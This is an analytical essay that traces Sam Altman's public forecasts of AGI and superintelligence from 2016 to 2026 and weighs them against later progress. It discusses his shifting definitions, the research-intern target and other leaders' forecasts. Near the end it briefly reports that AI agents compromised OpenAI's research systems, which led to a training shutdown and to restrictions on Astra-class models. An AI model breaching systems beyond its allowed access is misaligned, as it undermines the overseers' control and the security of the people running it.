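Altman's main essays give no date for AGI. In interviews between 2016 and early 2026, he spoke more loosely than he wrote, and sometimes more boldly, but he still seldom gave a year for AGI itself. His firmest statement about it came in January 2025, when he denied that OpenAI had built it.

### Early remarks

In October 2016 The New Yorker published a profile of Altman, who was then running Y Combinator. The San Francisco news site SFist (2016) described the Altman in the profile as seeing an AI apocalypse "far along the horizon". The phrase is SFist's own, so it is weak evidence of any date he had in mind.

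OpenAI was less than a year old when the profile was published, and AI did not yet look threatening. Gruber (2023), a technology blogger who reread the profile after ChatGPT came out, quotes its remark that the technology "hardly seems almighty yet". The magazine's examples were Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had quickly taught to post hateful slogans, and a software-written pop song that sounded like the Beatles, "if the Beatles were cyborgs".

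Altman said a little more about his timeline in January 2019, nine months after OpenAI published its Charter. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him before an audience in San Francisco for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent*. Cowen asked how optimistic he was that the Bay Area would allow enough building to cut housing prices by a fifth. Altman replied that "if you believe what I believe about the timeline to AGI", and about its effect on the world, it was hard to think about anything else. He said he had not thought deeply about how to solve any other problem for several years.

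Altman brought up the timeline himself, and Cowen moved on without asking what it was. The remark shows that Altman had a timeline and that it affected how he spent his time, but not that it was short. Someone who expected AGI to have an enormous effect might neglect housing policy even if they thought it was thirty years away.

The threshold was also very high. When an audience member asked what work would be left for people, Altman described a machine "smarter than humans in every way". The threshold in OpenAI's Charter is lower, requiring only systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A person could expect such systems decades before the machine Altman described, so his timeline would have meant little without knowing which threshold it was for.

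Altman was willing to predict dates on other subjects. In the same conversation, he said he believed that within the next decade researchers would get more energy out of nuclear fusion than they put in. He added that the first commercial system might follow ten or more years later, because debugging the engineering could take so long. He gave a measurable result and a date, and allowed separately for the time between invention and use. He made no comparable forecast for AI, which he said took up most of his time.

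### A joke and a change of mind in 2023

On 18 September 2023, an X account called Jimmy Apples posted "AGI has been achieved internally". About a week later, Altman posted the same claim in r/singularity, a Reddit forum. It was his first Reddit comment in seven years, according to *Sam Altman teases AGI* (Cheung, 2023). He soon edited the comment to add that he was "just memeing", that OpenAI's followers had "no chill", and that AGI, when achieved, would not be announced in a Reddit comment, as quoted by DailyAI.

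Altman's unprompted joke that AGI had been achieved internally has no value as a forecast, but it referred to the same event he later described to TIME. Some people were unsure whether to believe him. *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, an essay published by The Algorithmic Bridge in the same period, first called the claim untrue, then admitted that outsiders did not really know, because OpenAI had become too secretive and people did not agree on what AGI meant. Both problems remained when Altman spoke seriously about AGI in 2026.

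The following month he went on Joe Rogan's podcast. In a clip from the interview, PowerfulJRE's *OpenAI CEO on Artificial Intelligence Changing Society*, Rogan asked how long it would be before "we're literally dealing with a god", if AI became sentient and could build better versions of itself. Altman didn't give a number. He said he used to think of AGI as a binary moment, but had been "totally wrong about that" and now saw a continuum of intelligence and a smooth exponential curve.

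He then split Rogan's question in two. One part was how long it would take to reach the first milestone of AGI, "whatever that's gonna be". He said most people by then expected a few years or a few decades. The other was the speed of takeoff, meaning how quickly that first AGI would lead to a system capable of rapid self-improvement. He said some very smart people had once expected this to take one to three days, which seemed unlikely to him given the technology. He thought the world was heading for short timelines and a slow takeoff, which he also considered the safest combination.

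"Short" most likely means a few years, since the alternative he mentioned was a few decades. But even if AGI comes soon, Rogan's god could still be a long way off. Altman said that even a takeoff of one or three decades would be the blink of an eye in historical terms. If the first AGI came in 2028, such a takeoff would end between 2038 and 2058. A listener who remembered only "short timelines" could easily have expected the god by 2030.

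Earlier in the clip, Altman said he found very specific predictions difficult because the technology had developed so differently from what he had expected. He also said AI was much better at tasks than at jobs. It could do small pieces of work very well but sometimes went badly wrong, so a job still needed a person. He therefore thought in 2023 that AI lacked autonomy, among other things, but he did not say whether AGI required it.

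Altman gave his next date in March 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he expected "quite capable" systems by the end of the decade, and possibly somewhat sooner. The date was clearer than the phrase "quite capable", which many users would already have applied to GPT-4, then a year old. The remark suggests when he expected something impressive, but no later system could prove it wrong.

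### How "AGI in 2025" became a forecast

In November 2024 Garry Tan, then head of Y Combinator, ended an interview by asking Altman what he was excited about in 2025 and what was to come. Metacast's software-generated transcript, *How To Build The Future*, gives the first answer as "AGI?", followed by "Excited for that". Altman then said he would probably be having a child and had never been so excited about anything.

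On 25 November, Robb (2024) wrote in *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us* that Altman believed AI would at least equal human intelligence within a year. Robb attributed this to "a recent interview", apparently the one with Tan. But Tan had asked what Altman was looking forward to, not when AGI would arrive. Altman could have been excited about the next year's progress towards AGI without expecting to reach it by then.

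Altman had given a much fuller answer earlier in the interview. He said that for the first time he felt OpenAI knew what to do, but that there were some known unknowns, that building AGI would "still take a huge amount of work" and that "it'll take a while". Two months later, in *Reflections*, he repeated the claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but without these warnings. The fuller answer makes it unlikely that he was sincerely forecasting AGI within about thirteen months, although he also told Tan that things would go much faster than people appreciated.

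Tan also asked him to explain OpenAI's levels, which the company had drawn up because AGI had become a "badly overloaded word". Altman described five:

1. Chatbots.
2. Reasoners, which he thought OpenAI had reached earlier that year with its model o1.
3. Agents, which can go off and do longer tasks, and ask people for help when they need it.
4. Innovators, which can explore something poorly understood over a long period, as a scientist does, and work it out.
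5. Systems that do the same on the scale of a whole company or organization. He called this level "slightly amorphous".

He expected agents sooner than most people did. He had thought for a while that getting from agents to innovators would be much harder and would need new ideas, but a demonstration at a recent hackathon had helped change his mind. A start-up called Camfer had used o1 to improve an aircraft wing section step by step, from a design that could not fly to one with competitive lift. This convinced him that people could get a great deal of innovation out of existing models by using them creatively.

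The demonstration is weak evidence for that conclusion. Lift is a single number that a program can calculate after every change, so the system could always measure its progress. Altman describes an innovator as working on something that nobody understands well, where it may be unclear for months what progress would look like. Camfer had shown that a model could optimize a design, which is useful but much easier.

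The five levels describe progress better than the word "AGI" does, but they don't establish which level counts as AGI. In January 2025, Altman told Bloomberg that for each of the five levels, one could find people who would call it AGI, PYMNTS reported. He may himself draw the line near the fourth level, innovators, since in 2026 he described Astra's expected ability to invent things as "AGI-like".

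### Sooner, but less important

In late 2024, Altman came closer to giving a date for AGI itself. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'* reported that he thought OpenAI could reach AGI within the next five years, or by about the end of 2029, and that society would change "surprisingly little". Because of the words "could" and "within", the remark is consistent with AGI arriving in 2025 or not arriving by 2030.

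He returned to the theme in December at The New York Times's DealBook conference. Quartz quotes his guess that OpenAI or others would "hit AGI sooner than most people in the world think" and that "it will matter much less". He said the world would go on in mostly the same way, with faster growth. He was lowering expectations of what AGI would do. Quartz describes this as backtracking from a prediction of AGI in 2025, but he had probably not made that prediction, and he was still saying AGI would come early.

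If AI systems did most paid work better than people and companies used them for it, the world could hardly go on in mostly the same way. Altman may have meant that such systems would exist for years before companies reorganized around them. Or he may have meant a weaker system, which would explain why it was coming sooner and would matter less. His remark fits both explanations, so an audience that heard AGI was coming soon could not tell which one he believed.

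He also told DealBook that there would be "a long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence. Three months earlier he had written that superintelligence was possible in a few thousand days, which most naturally means between 2030 and 2032. The two remarks are hard to reconcile unless he expected AGI well before the end of his five years. AGI in late 2029 would leave at most three years before superintelligence, and perhaps only a few months, while AGI in 2026 would leave four to six years.

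### The denial of January 2025

*Reflections* appeared on 5 January 2025 and quickly drew objections. TIME reported on 8 January that Gary Marcus, a commentator on AI, disputed Altman's view that AGI was "basically a solved problem". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said categorical declarations seemed "ungrounded" because it was so uncertain whether existing hardware could support AGI. Suleyman had a stake in the question because the AGI clause was still in force.

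Other people thought Altman had said too little. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) described rumours on X that OpenAI already had AGI in secret. OpenAI employees had been posting excited hints about new models. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, theorised that they were excited because OpenAI's reasoning models could produce data for training better ones, so the company might have passed the point where its AI could automate the rest of the research.

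On 20 January Altman replied on X that the hype was "out of control again" and wrote, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it". He told people to cut their expectations by a factor of 100, although he promised some "cool stuff". Three days earlier Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had written that plenty of research problems were still unsolved.

This short, unsolicited post is more precise than most of Altman's long interviews. In it, he distinguishes building AGI from deploying it and denies both. He was also in a position to know what OpenAI had at the time, whereas he could only guess what it would have in five years.

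The denial is also more believable because it dampened excitement about Altman's own company. He did have one reason to make it even if it was not quite true, since a rumour that OpenAI had secretly built AGI could have alarmed Microsoft during their negotiations. But Brown's post supports him, and there is little reason to doubt that OpenAI had nothing in January 2025 that Altman would have called AGI.

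### Pressed for a definition

In March 2025 Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, asked Altman outright what AGI was and what his current definition would be. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman replied that it was a "fuzzy boundary" and that the term had become "almost completely devalued". He then listed what other people meant by it:

- doing some fraction of the economy's valuable work
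- being good at a wide range of things
- not making silly mistakes
- being able to improve itself.

The first item resembles the Charter's definition, but Altman did not mention the Charter or say which meaning he preferred. He thought AGI was already here by many people's definitions, especially if one could show someone from 2020 the models of 2025.

Altman had denied two months earlier that OpenAI had built AGI. The two remarks are compatible if his standard for AGI was stricter than the one many people used. He evidently had some standard, since he could not otherwise have known that the rumours were wrong, but he didn't tell Thompson what it was.

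Thompson then gave his own definition of AGI. He would count an agent as AGI if he could give it a goal and rely on it to work out the steps, even if it could only do one job. He admitted that AGI used to mean much more than this, and he called the older idea superintelligence. Altman objected that such an agent might be good at one class of tasks and useless at others, but conceded that some employees are like that too. Altman then asked whether Thompson would say OpenAI had made AGI if it built a great autonomous coding agent. Thompson said yes, and Altman joked about getting a gold star.

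The friendly exchange shows how easily a company could meet a definition that someone else had loosened for it. Thompson's definition of AGI requires almost no breadth, so a coding agent that could not draft a contract or plan a lesson would qualify. OpenAI could then have truthfully reported that a respected analyst agreed it had AGI.

Thompson mentioned the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that AI had not yet made any scientific breakthroughs, and asked Altman why. Altman thought the models "just aren't smart enough yet", though he had heard from scientists that OpenAI's research tool helped them make discoveries much faster, which he considered about as good. Seventeen months later, in August 2026, he expected the next model, Astra, to invent things that mattered. He seems to associate this ability most closely with AGI, and the change in his view of it is easier to interpret than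 anything he said about the term itself.

### Years for agents, discoveries and robots

At an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia in the spring of 2025, someone asked Altman where most of the value in AI would come from over the next twelve months. In Sequoia's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, he said that 2025 would be the year of agents that do work, particularly coding. He expected AI to discover more new things in 2026, and perhaps to make very large scientific discoveries or help people make them. He guessed that in 2027 robots would go from a curiosity to creating serious economic value.

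He called this an "off the top of my head kind of guess". Within about two months, he published nearly the same schedule in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he treated the agents as having already arrived and hedged only the discoveries and the robots. He may have thought the schedule over and still agreed with it. But readers could not tell from the essay that he had first offered these years off the cuff, in answer to an audience question, so his written dates are not necessarily more considered than his spoken ones.

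The schedule doesn't mention AGI. Agents and innovators are the third and fourth of OpenAI's levels, so Altman was in effect saying that the company would reach one level in 2025 and the next in 2026. If he regarded innovators as AGI or close to it, the schedule implied his claim to TIME more than a year before he made it. He did not make that connection at the event, and he told the audience that OpenAI took its research one or two steps at a time. He distrusted people who started from a grand goal and worked backwards.

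Another of Altman's answers at the event is relevant to continual learning, which he listed in July 2026 among the things AI still lacked. An audience member asked whether companies should keep customizing models for particular uses. Altman said the ideal would be a very small reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context. A trillion tokens, the pieces of text a model reads, would be enough to hold every book, email and conversation in a person's life. "The model never retrains," he said; it would read everything again each time.

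This is close to Brockman's view in 2026 that written notes may be good enough, and it seems to make continual learning in the strict sense unnecessary. Altman may have changed his mind over the following year, or he may have used "continual learning" loosely in July 2026, for any system that improves at its work with experience. If he used it loosely, his ideal model would qualify, and AGI by December would need much more memory but no new way of training. Under either explanation, something was missing in 2025, since he said at the Sequoia event that OpenAI could not yet build such a model.

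### Two dates for superintelligence

On 16 June 2025 Altman spoke at AI Startup School, an event for young founders in San Francisco. The Singju Post's *The Future of OpenAI, ChatGPT’s Origins, and Building AI Hardware* quotes him as expecting "unimaginable super intelligence" in 10 or 20 years (between 2035 and 2045), unless something went hugely wrong. The quote comes from a short opening that precedes the interview and seems to join remarks from different parts of the conversation, so he may have been describing what OpenAI's early supporters believed.

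Three months later, Altman named a much earlier year. In an interview in Berlin, he told Jan Philipp Burgard, the editor-in-chief of the German newspaper Die Welt, that he would be "very surprised" if there were no models beyond human ability by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). He also thought GPT-5, which OpenAI had launched the month before, was already smarter than him in many ways.

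If both reports are accurate, the dates are at least five years apart. Different thresholds may explain some of that gap. A model need not be unimaginable to do things that no person can, and AlphaFold had already done so in predicting the shapes of proteins. "Beyond human ability" is also a much easier threshold to meet in one field than in all of them.

News reports made it harder to tell which threshold Altman meant. *Sam Altman predicts Artificial General Intelligence by 2030*, midian182's post on the technology site TechSpot, refers to AGI in its headline, but its first sentence defines AGI as AI "vastly smarter than humans" and reports that Altman expected superintelligence by 2030. A reader who skimmed the headline would have concluded that he expected AGI by 2030, four years later than the date he gave TIME the following summer. As the terms are usually used, he had given Burgard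 a date for superintelligence, which would have to come after AGI.

Altman also predicted in Berlin that AI would take over 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks in the economy in the not very distant future. That is less than the "most" in the Charter's definition, so judged by a count of tasks, the definition might not be met even if the prediction came true. But Altman was talking about how much work AI would actually do, while the Charter's definition is about what AI can do better than people.

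### From "will whoosh by" to "whooshed by"

By August 2025 Altman was calling AGI "not a super useful term". In December he said on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI had perhaps already "whooshed by" with surprisingly little effect on society, according to Windows Central.

A year earlier he had used almost the same words for something that might happen within five years. If he meant the same thing both times, his forecast had come true four years early. But then it would have made no sense to tell TIME eight months later that OpenAI would have AGI by the end of 2026, because by then the company would have had it for at least a year. His threshold in August 2026 must have been higher than the one AI had perhaps passed in December 2025.

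Altman would probably accept this. He had told Thompson that AI already met many people's definitions of AGI, and his December remark is best read as another comment on those definitions. Someone who remembers the old arguments about chatbots passing for human could well feel that something important had happened without much notice. The December remark isn't evidence that OpenAI had the system he later predicted by the end of 2025.

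The sources for early 2026 are poorer. Aivora AI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026* (2026), a blog post that collects his remarks, quotes him as telling Forbes that OpenAI "basically" had built AGI. It also reports that he told TreeHacks, a Stanford student hackathon, that AGI would be here in two years. The post is a weak source for his exact words, so neither remark should count for much on this source alone.

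If he did say both, then within a few months he described AGI as more or less finished and as two years away. Two years from early 2026 is early 2028, over a year later than the date he gave TIME that August. "Basically" could account for the difference, but two years is a large gap, and the simpler explanation is that he used "AGI" to mean different things to different audiences. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by late July he had gone further and said that the singularity had arrived.

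### What his interviews can show

Altman's interviews are good evidence of what he was willing to say in public on a given day. They show that by the end of 2024 he was comfortable talking about AGI within a few years, and that he did not mind when people took his remarks as more dramatic than they were. They can also show what he avoided saying. For example, when Thompson gave him a clear opportunity to repeat OpenAI's definition of AGI, he listed other people's definitions instead.

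Altman's answers depended heavily on the question. When Rogan asked about a god, Altman talked about takeoff speeds, and when Tan asked what he was excited about, he mentioned AGI and a baby. No interviewer in these exchanges asked him for the probability that a system meeting a stated definition would exist by a stated date, so listeners have to guess his confidence from phrases such as "my guess" and "very surprised". People use "very surprised" for outcomes they give a one-in-five chance as well as for those they give a one-in-fifty chance. If Altman made fifty predictions of that kind, he should expect to be wrong ten times in the first case and once in the second.

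Journalists also choose which answers to report. Suppose a CEO gives ten interviews in a year and makes an honest guess about when AGI will arrive in each. His guesses vary with his mood, covering every whole number from two to eleven years, and average six and a half. If the press reports only the two shortest, the public will think he expects AGI in two or three years, even though every report is accurate. Something similar may have happened to Altman in November 2024, when a passing remark spread more widely than his statement that AGI would take a while.

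Altman himself has given reasons for caution. In 2019, when Cowen mentioned a report that researchers had cured cancer, Altman replied that it was dangerous just to trust smart people, especially those with "an incentive to hawk their own book". He told Thompson that he regretted some of OpenAI's language about GPT-2, an early model the company held back in 2019 as possibly dangerous, because he could see why people took that language for hype. He also told Tan that OpenAI had been "badly wrong" many times about how AGI and the company would develop.

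Tan asked whether OpenAI had known how good GPT-4 was before its customers did. Altman said that the staff had run their own tests and were very impressed, but that nobody could be sure until customers had used it, because "you're always too impressed with your own work." The system he described to TIME would be internal, so he might have only his own and his colleagues' impressions to go on when deciding whether to call it AGI.

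## How the dates, the meaning and the confidence moved

Altman gave a date for AGI at least three times between late 2024 and August 2026. Each date was earlier than the one before, and he sounded surer each time. AI may have improved faster than he expected, or he may have lowered the threshold for calling something AGI. Several of his other forecasts can now be checked against what happened, which helps to distinguish these explanations.

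### The claims side by side

The table lists AGI, superintelligence and automated research separately because they have different thresholds. The remaining time is the period from the day Altman spoke to the last day on which his claim could come true.

| Subject | Day said | Threshold | Event | Target date | Remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Late 2024 | AGI, undefined | OpenAI reaches it | About the end of 2029 | 5 years |
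| AGI | Early January 2025 | AGI, undefined | Somebody develops it | 20 January 2029 | 4 years |
| AGI | 26 August 2026 | A system Altman would call AGI | OpenAI has it internally | 31 December 2026 | 127 days |
| Superintelligence | May 2023 | Above expert level in most domains, with a large corporation's output | Such systems exist | May 2033 | 10 years |
| Superintelligence | 23 September 2024 | Superintelligence, undefined | The world has it | March 2030 to December 2032 | 5.5 to 8.2 years |
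| Superintelligence | September 2025 | Models that do things people cannot | Such models exist | End of 2030 | About 5 years |
| Superintelligence | Early 2026 | More intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | The capacity exists | End of 2028 | Nearly 3 years |
| Automated research | 28 October 2025 | An intern-level research assistant | OpenAI has it | September 2026 | 11 months |
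| Automated research | 28 October 2025 | A "legitimate AI researcher" | OpenAI has it | March 2028 | 2.4 years |
| Automated research | 8 June 2026 | AI does a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research | OpenAI uses it this way | March 2028 | 1.8 years |

In January 2025, Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during the presidential term about to begin, which ends on 20 January 2029. TIME covered the remarks, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, summarizes them.

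When Altman posted *Reflections* on 5 January 2025, the old target was 1,476 days away. When TIME published its article 598 days later (about 1.6 years), the old target was still 878 days away, but his new one was only 127 days away. He had brought the target date forward by 751 days, or just over two years.

Altman's dates for superintelligence also moved more than four years earlier between May 2023 and early 2026, but the thresholds are too different for a fair comparison. In September 2025 he talked about "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quoted him. A few months later he suggested that data centres could hold more than half of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close*. The later threshold is about quantity, so data centres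 could meet it by running billions of copies of a system no cleverer than an ordinary office worker.

Altman's colleagues did not always give the same dates he did. In October 2025 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought superintelligence might be less than a decade away, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. That allows for any date up to October 2035, almost three years after the latest date that Altman's "a few thousand days" most naturally suggests.

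### Why the two AGI dates are compatible

If "AGI" means the same thing in both claims, Altman's forecast that OpenAI will have AGI by the end of 2026 implies his January 2025 forecast that somebody will develop it by January 2029. The reverse is not true, because the earlier forecast will still have more than two years left if 2026 ends without a system that he would call AGI.

The change of deadline also reveals less about his expectations than it seems to. Suppose that in January 2025 two forecasters divide their beliefs about AGI like this:

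| Arrival | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | 20% | 60% |
| From 2027 to 20 January 2029 | 45% | 15% |
| Later, or never | 35% | 25% |

Both forecasters can honestly say that AGI will probably arrive during the presidential term. If both predict in August 2026 that it will arrive by December, the first has changed her mind a great deal, while the second may not have changed hers. Altman could have been like either one. A presidential term is a convenient period to name in an interview, and he may have chosen it without considering whether a shorter one would do.

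Altman's wording became more confident as his timelines shortened. In late 2024 he said that OpenAI "could" reach AGI within five years, and in January 2025 that AGI would "probably" come within about four. In August 2026 he told TIME that OpenAI "would have" it in four months, although that wording comes from summaries of the interview. A shorter deadline is harder to meet if the threshold for AGI stays the same, so his greater confidence implies either better progress than he had expected or a lower threshold.

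The increase was not steady, though. In early 2026 Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", as quoted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He thought AGI would still take a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs, though not a big one. This clarification is more useful than the original remark because it shows that he had a literal meaning of AGI in mind, which OpenAI's models did not yet meet.

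### Agents and new insights

Altman wrote in *Reflections* that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counts this as a miss. By August 2026 it had settled only five forecasts, by various people, and graded four of them as misses.

It is harsh to call a sentence containing "may" a miss, and people did use agents in 2025, especially for programming. But the material change did not come that year, even at OpenAI, where one would expect to see it early. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. Agents began working more total hours than the research staff in about June. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, at the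 prices OpenAI charges its customers.

Altman was therefore about half a year too early about his own company's researchers, and probably further off for most other businesses. According to Todd's review of AI forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI assisted with about 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025. This was more than most forecasters had expected, but the figure includes every kind of AI assistance, and agents can account for only part of it.

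Altman did much better with his prediction that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights. Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, as Fried reported at its launch. By October, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

Few specialists expected anything like this so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd himself gave it a 7 per cent chance of happening by December 2027. Altman had set a lower threshold, since an insight can be new without solving a famous problem, and he had said only that very large discoveries were possible in 2026. But in 2025 he named the right year, which many experts would then have thought far too early.

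### The research intern and the automated researcher

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He described these two targets as the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme.

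On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. It defined a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result.

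The objection is fair, and the standard may also have become easier. When OpenAI announced the target, Pachocki described an intern that would significantly accelerate human research, according to The Decoder. The September definition requires the system to complete tasks but not to speed up research. OpenAI believes agents are speeding up its research, but it calls this an impression that many of its staff share and warns that the overall pace probably won't match its numbers.

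The best-known of those numbers is the 3.1 agent-workdays that OpenAI's research organization used per human workday in mid-August. A researcher who runs four agents for 6.2 hours each uses 24.8 agent-hours, or 3.1 eight-hour days, even if three of the four produce nothing useful. The figure therefore measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

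The drop in requests for human help is less striking than the other evidence but more convincing. OpenAI's researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and the company does not think they took their questions to another human-run channel. Attendance also fell at the office hours several teams held to help with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers had little reason to ask colleagues for help less often unless agents were solving many of their problems.

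The agents still needed a good deal of supervision. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Human interns need supervision too, so this does not disqualify the agents. OpenAI probably met its target on time, by a definition that most people who have supervised interns would recognize. But the company's intervention figure covers tasks of up to about a day, and the hardest part of its definition concerns tasks that last several days.

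The second target is much harder. OpenAI described the March 2028 researcher as a system capable of "autonomously delivering on larger research projects", according to TechCrunch. In September 2026, people at OpenAI still set research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. Even if an AI intern did ten times as many well-defined tasks, it would not be a researcher, because somebody else would still have to choose and define them.

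Safety measures could also delay the second target. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. It paused an important stage of training for its latest models for two weeks. In August, when Astra appeared to have critical hacking abilities, new restrictions cut the computing power used for training and experiments with Astra-class models by another 59.2 per cent in a week. Researchers offset about 85 per cent of this reduction by moving work to other models. Based on OpenAI's figures, the total computing power used for training and experiments fell by only about 2 per cent.

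The restrictions therefore slowed work on OpenAI's strongest models while leaving the company's total effort almost unchanged. That could matter for the year-end forecast, since the system Altman would call AGI is presumably one of the strongest. But these interruptions all came before TIME published his forecast, so he had probably allowed for them.

### How other company leaders' forecasts turned out

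Todd compared different groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. For the most part, only company leaders overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that people would have forecast well by assuming that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

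Todd admits to the more common mistake of underestimating progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he had misread how benchmark scores rise. On the curve he describes, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes as much improvement as going from 10 to 20 per cent. Company leaders had the advantage of seeing the next models before the public did.

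Altman's record fits Todd's rule fairly well. Agents brought the material change he predicted to OpenAI about six months late, while new insights and the research intern arrived on time. If the same rule applied to the TIME forecast, the remaining 127 days could stretch to 381, and OpenAI would have its system between the end of December 2026 and 11 September 2027.

That range is only a rough guide, because Todd's rule describes company leaders as a group. The rule also works best for results that outsiders can measure, such as revenue or test scores, whereas Altman will judge his own forecast.

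### Whether progress was faster than he expected

If faster progress explains the earlier date, progress should have exceeded Altman's expectations at some point after January 2025, and his other predicted dates should have moved earlier too.

There is good evidence that the growth in AI revenue surprised OpenAI. On the July 2026 podcast that 龙 reported on, Altman recalled that at the start of 2025 the company had worried about whether its revenue would grow fast enough to pay for the computing power it was buying, and had expanded into consumer apps and media partly as insurance. He said this now sounded absurd, because the industry's revenue had grown more steeply than anyone expected. So when he predicted AGI during the presidential term, OpenAI was preparing for the possibility that AI would sell too slowly.

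Forecasters outside the industry were surprised as well. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic, its main rival, to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Customers are unlikely to have spent so much more unless the models had become more useful, though revenue is an imperfect measure of ability because a company can also sell more of the same product.

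Altman had been more cautious than some other company leaders, which may explain why he was surprised even though the leaders as a group were too optimistic. In January 2025, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were both predicting that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. Altman's date was up to three years later, so he had more room to err by predicting too late.

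AI improved faster than most people expected but more slowly than in *AI 2027*, one of the boldest well-known forecasts. That scenario, published in 2025, describes superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75 per cent. Todd puts overall progress at 70 to 90 per cent of that pace.

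Altman's other dates fit this explanation less well. The automated researcher was due in March 2028 when he announced it, and OpenAI gave the same date on 6 September 2026, eleven days after the TIME article. His date for robots may even have slipped. In the spring of 2025 he guessed that robots would create serious economic value in 2027, but by July 2026 he expected their popular breakthrough between the summers of 2028 and 2029. These are different thresholds, and robots could do valuable work in factories before the public took much notice. Still, if AI were two years ahead of schedule overall, it would be strange for these specific forecasts to be on schedule or late.

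One reason for the difference may be that company targets are harder to change than a chief executive's opinions. Teams plan their budgets and hiring around a target, and OpenAI has little to gain from replacing March 2028 with an earlier month that it might miss. The unchanged date is therefore weaker evidence than a fresh guess from Altman would be. By August 2026, he would also have seen unreleased models that made AGI look closer but didn't make it much easier to predict when AI would manage whole research projects.

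### Whether the threshold dropped

If Altman lowered his threshold for AGI, he should have begun to describe it in less demanding terms, expect less to change when it arrived, and associate the larger changes with something else.

Altman's descriptions of AGI became less demanding. In 2019 he described a machine "smarter than humans in every way", and he also once called AGI a "magic intelligence in the sky", according to Futurism. By February 2025 he was defining it as human-level ability in many fields, a lower standard than the OpenAI Charter's. In August 2026 he spoke of a system that he would call AGI, but gave no general definition.

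Altman also came to expect less from AGI. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that AGI could "elevate humanity" and give everyone "incredible new capabilities". In *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, Heath, who later interviewed Altman for TIME, contrasted this with Altman's prediction in December 2024 that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and matter much less.

Altman shifted his larger promises to superintelligence. In December 2026, as Sanders reported, he predicted nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold, and linked such advances to models much smarter than people. He was far less sure of their timing than of AGI's. He said it was hard to have a strong intuition about what such models could do and how quickly, and wondered whether the answer was "a thousand years or a hundred years or something else". A promise with so wide a range carries very little risk for the speaker,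 whereas AGI had become specific enough for him to name the month he expected it.

In between, he almost gave up on defining AGI. By August 2025 he no longer found the term useful, and *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) described this as part of a wider retreat from the word by an industry that had used it constantly at the start of the year. That October, Altman called the term "hugely overloaded" and said OpenAI would rather build an automated researcher and define what that meant than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. That policy was sensible, but he departed from it in August 2026, when he forecast AGI without defining it.

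Like Altman's June 2026 essay, the target for an automated researcher suggests that AGI has a modest meaning in the TIME forecast. AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", Altman's phrase in *Reflections*, would surely include a competent researcher, and OpenAI may not have one until March 2028.

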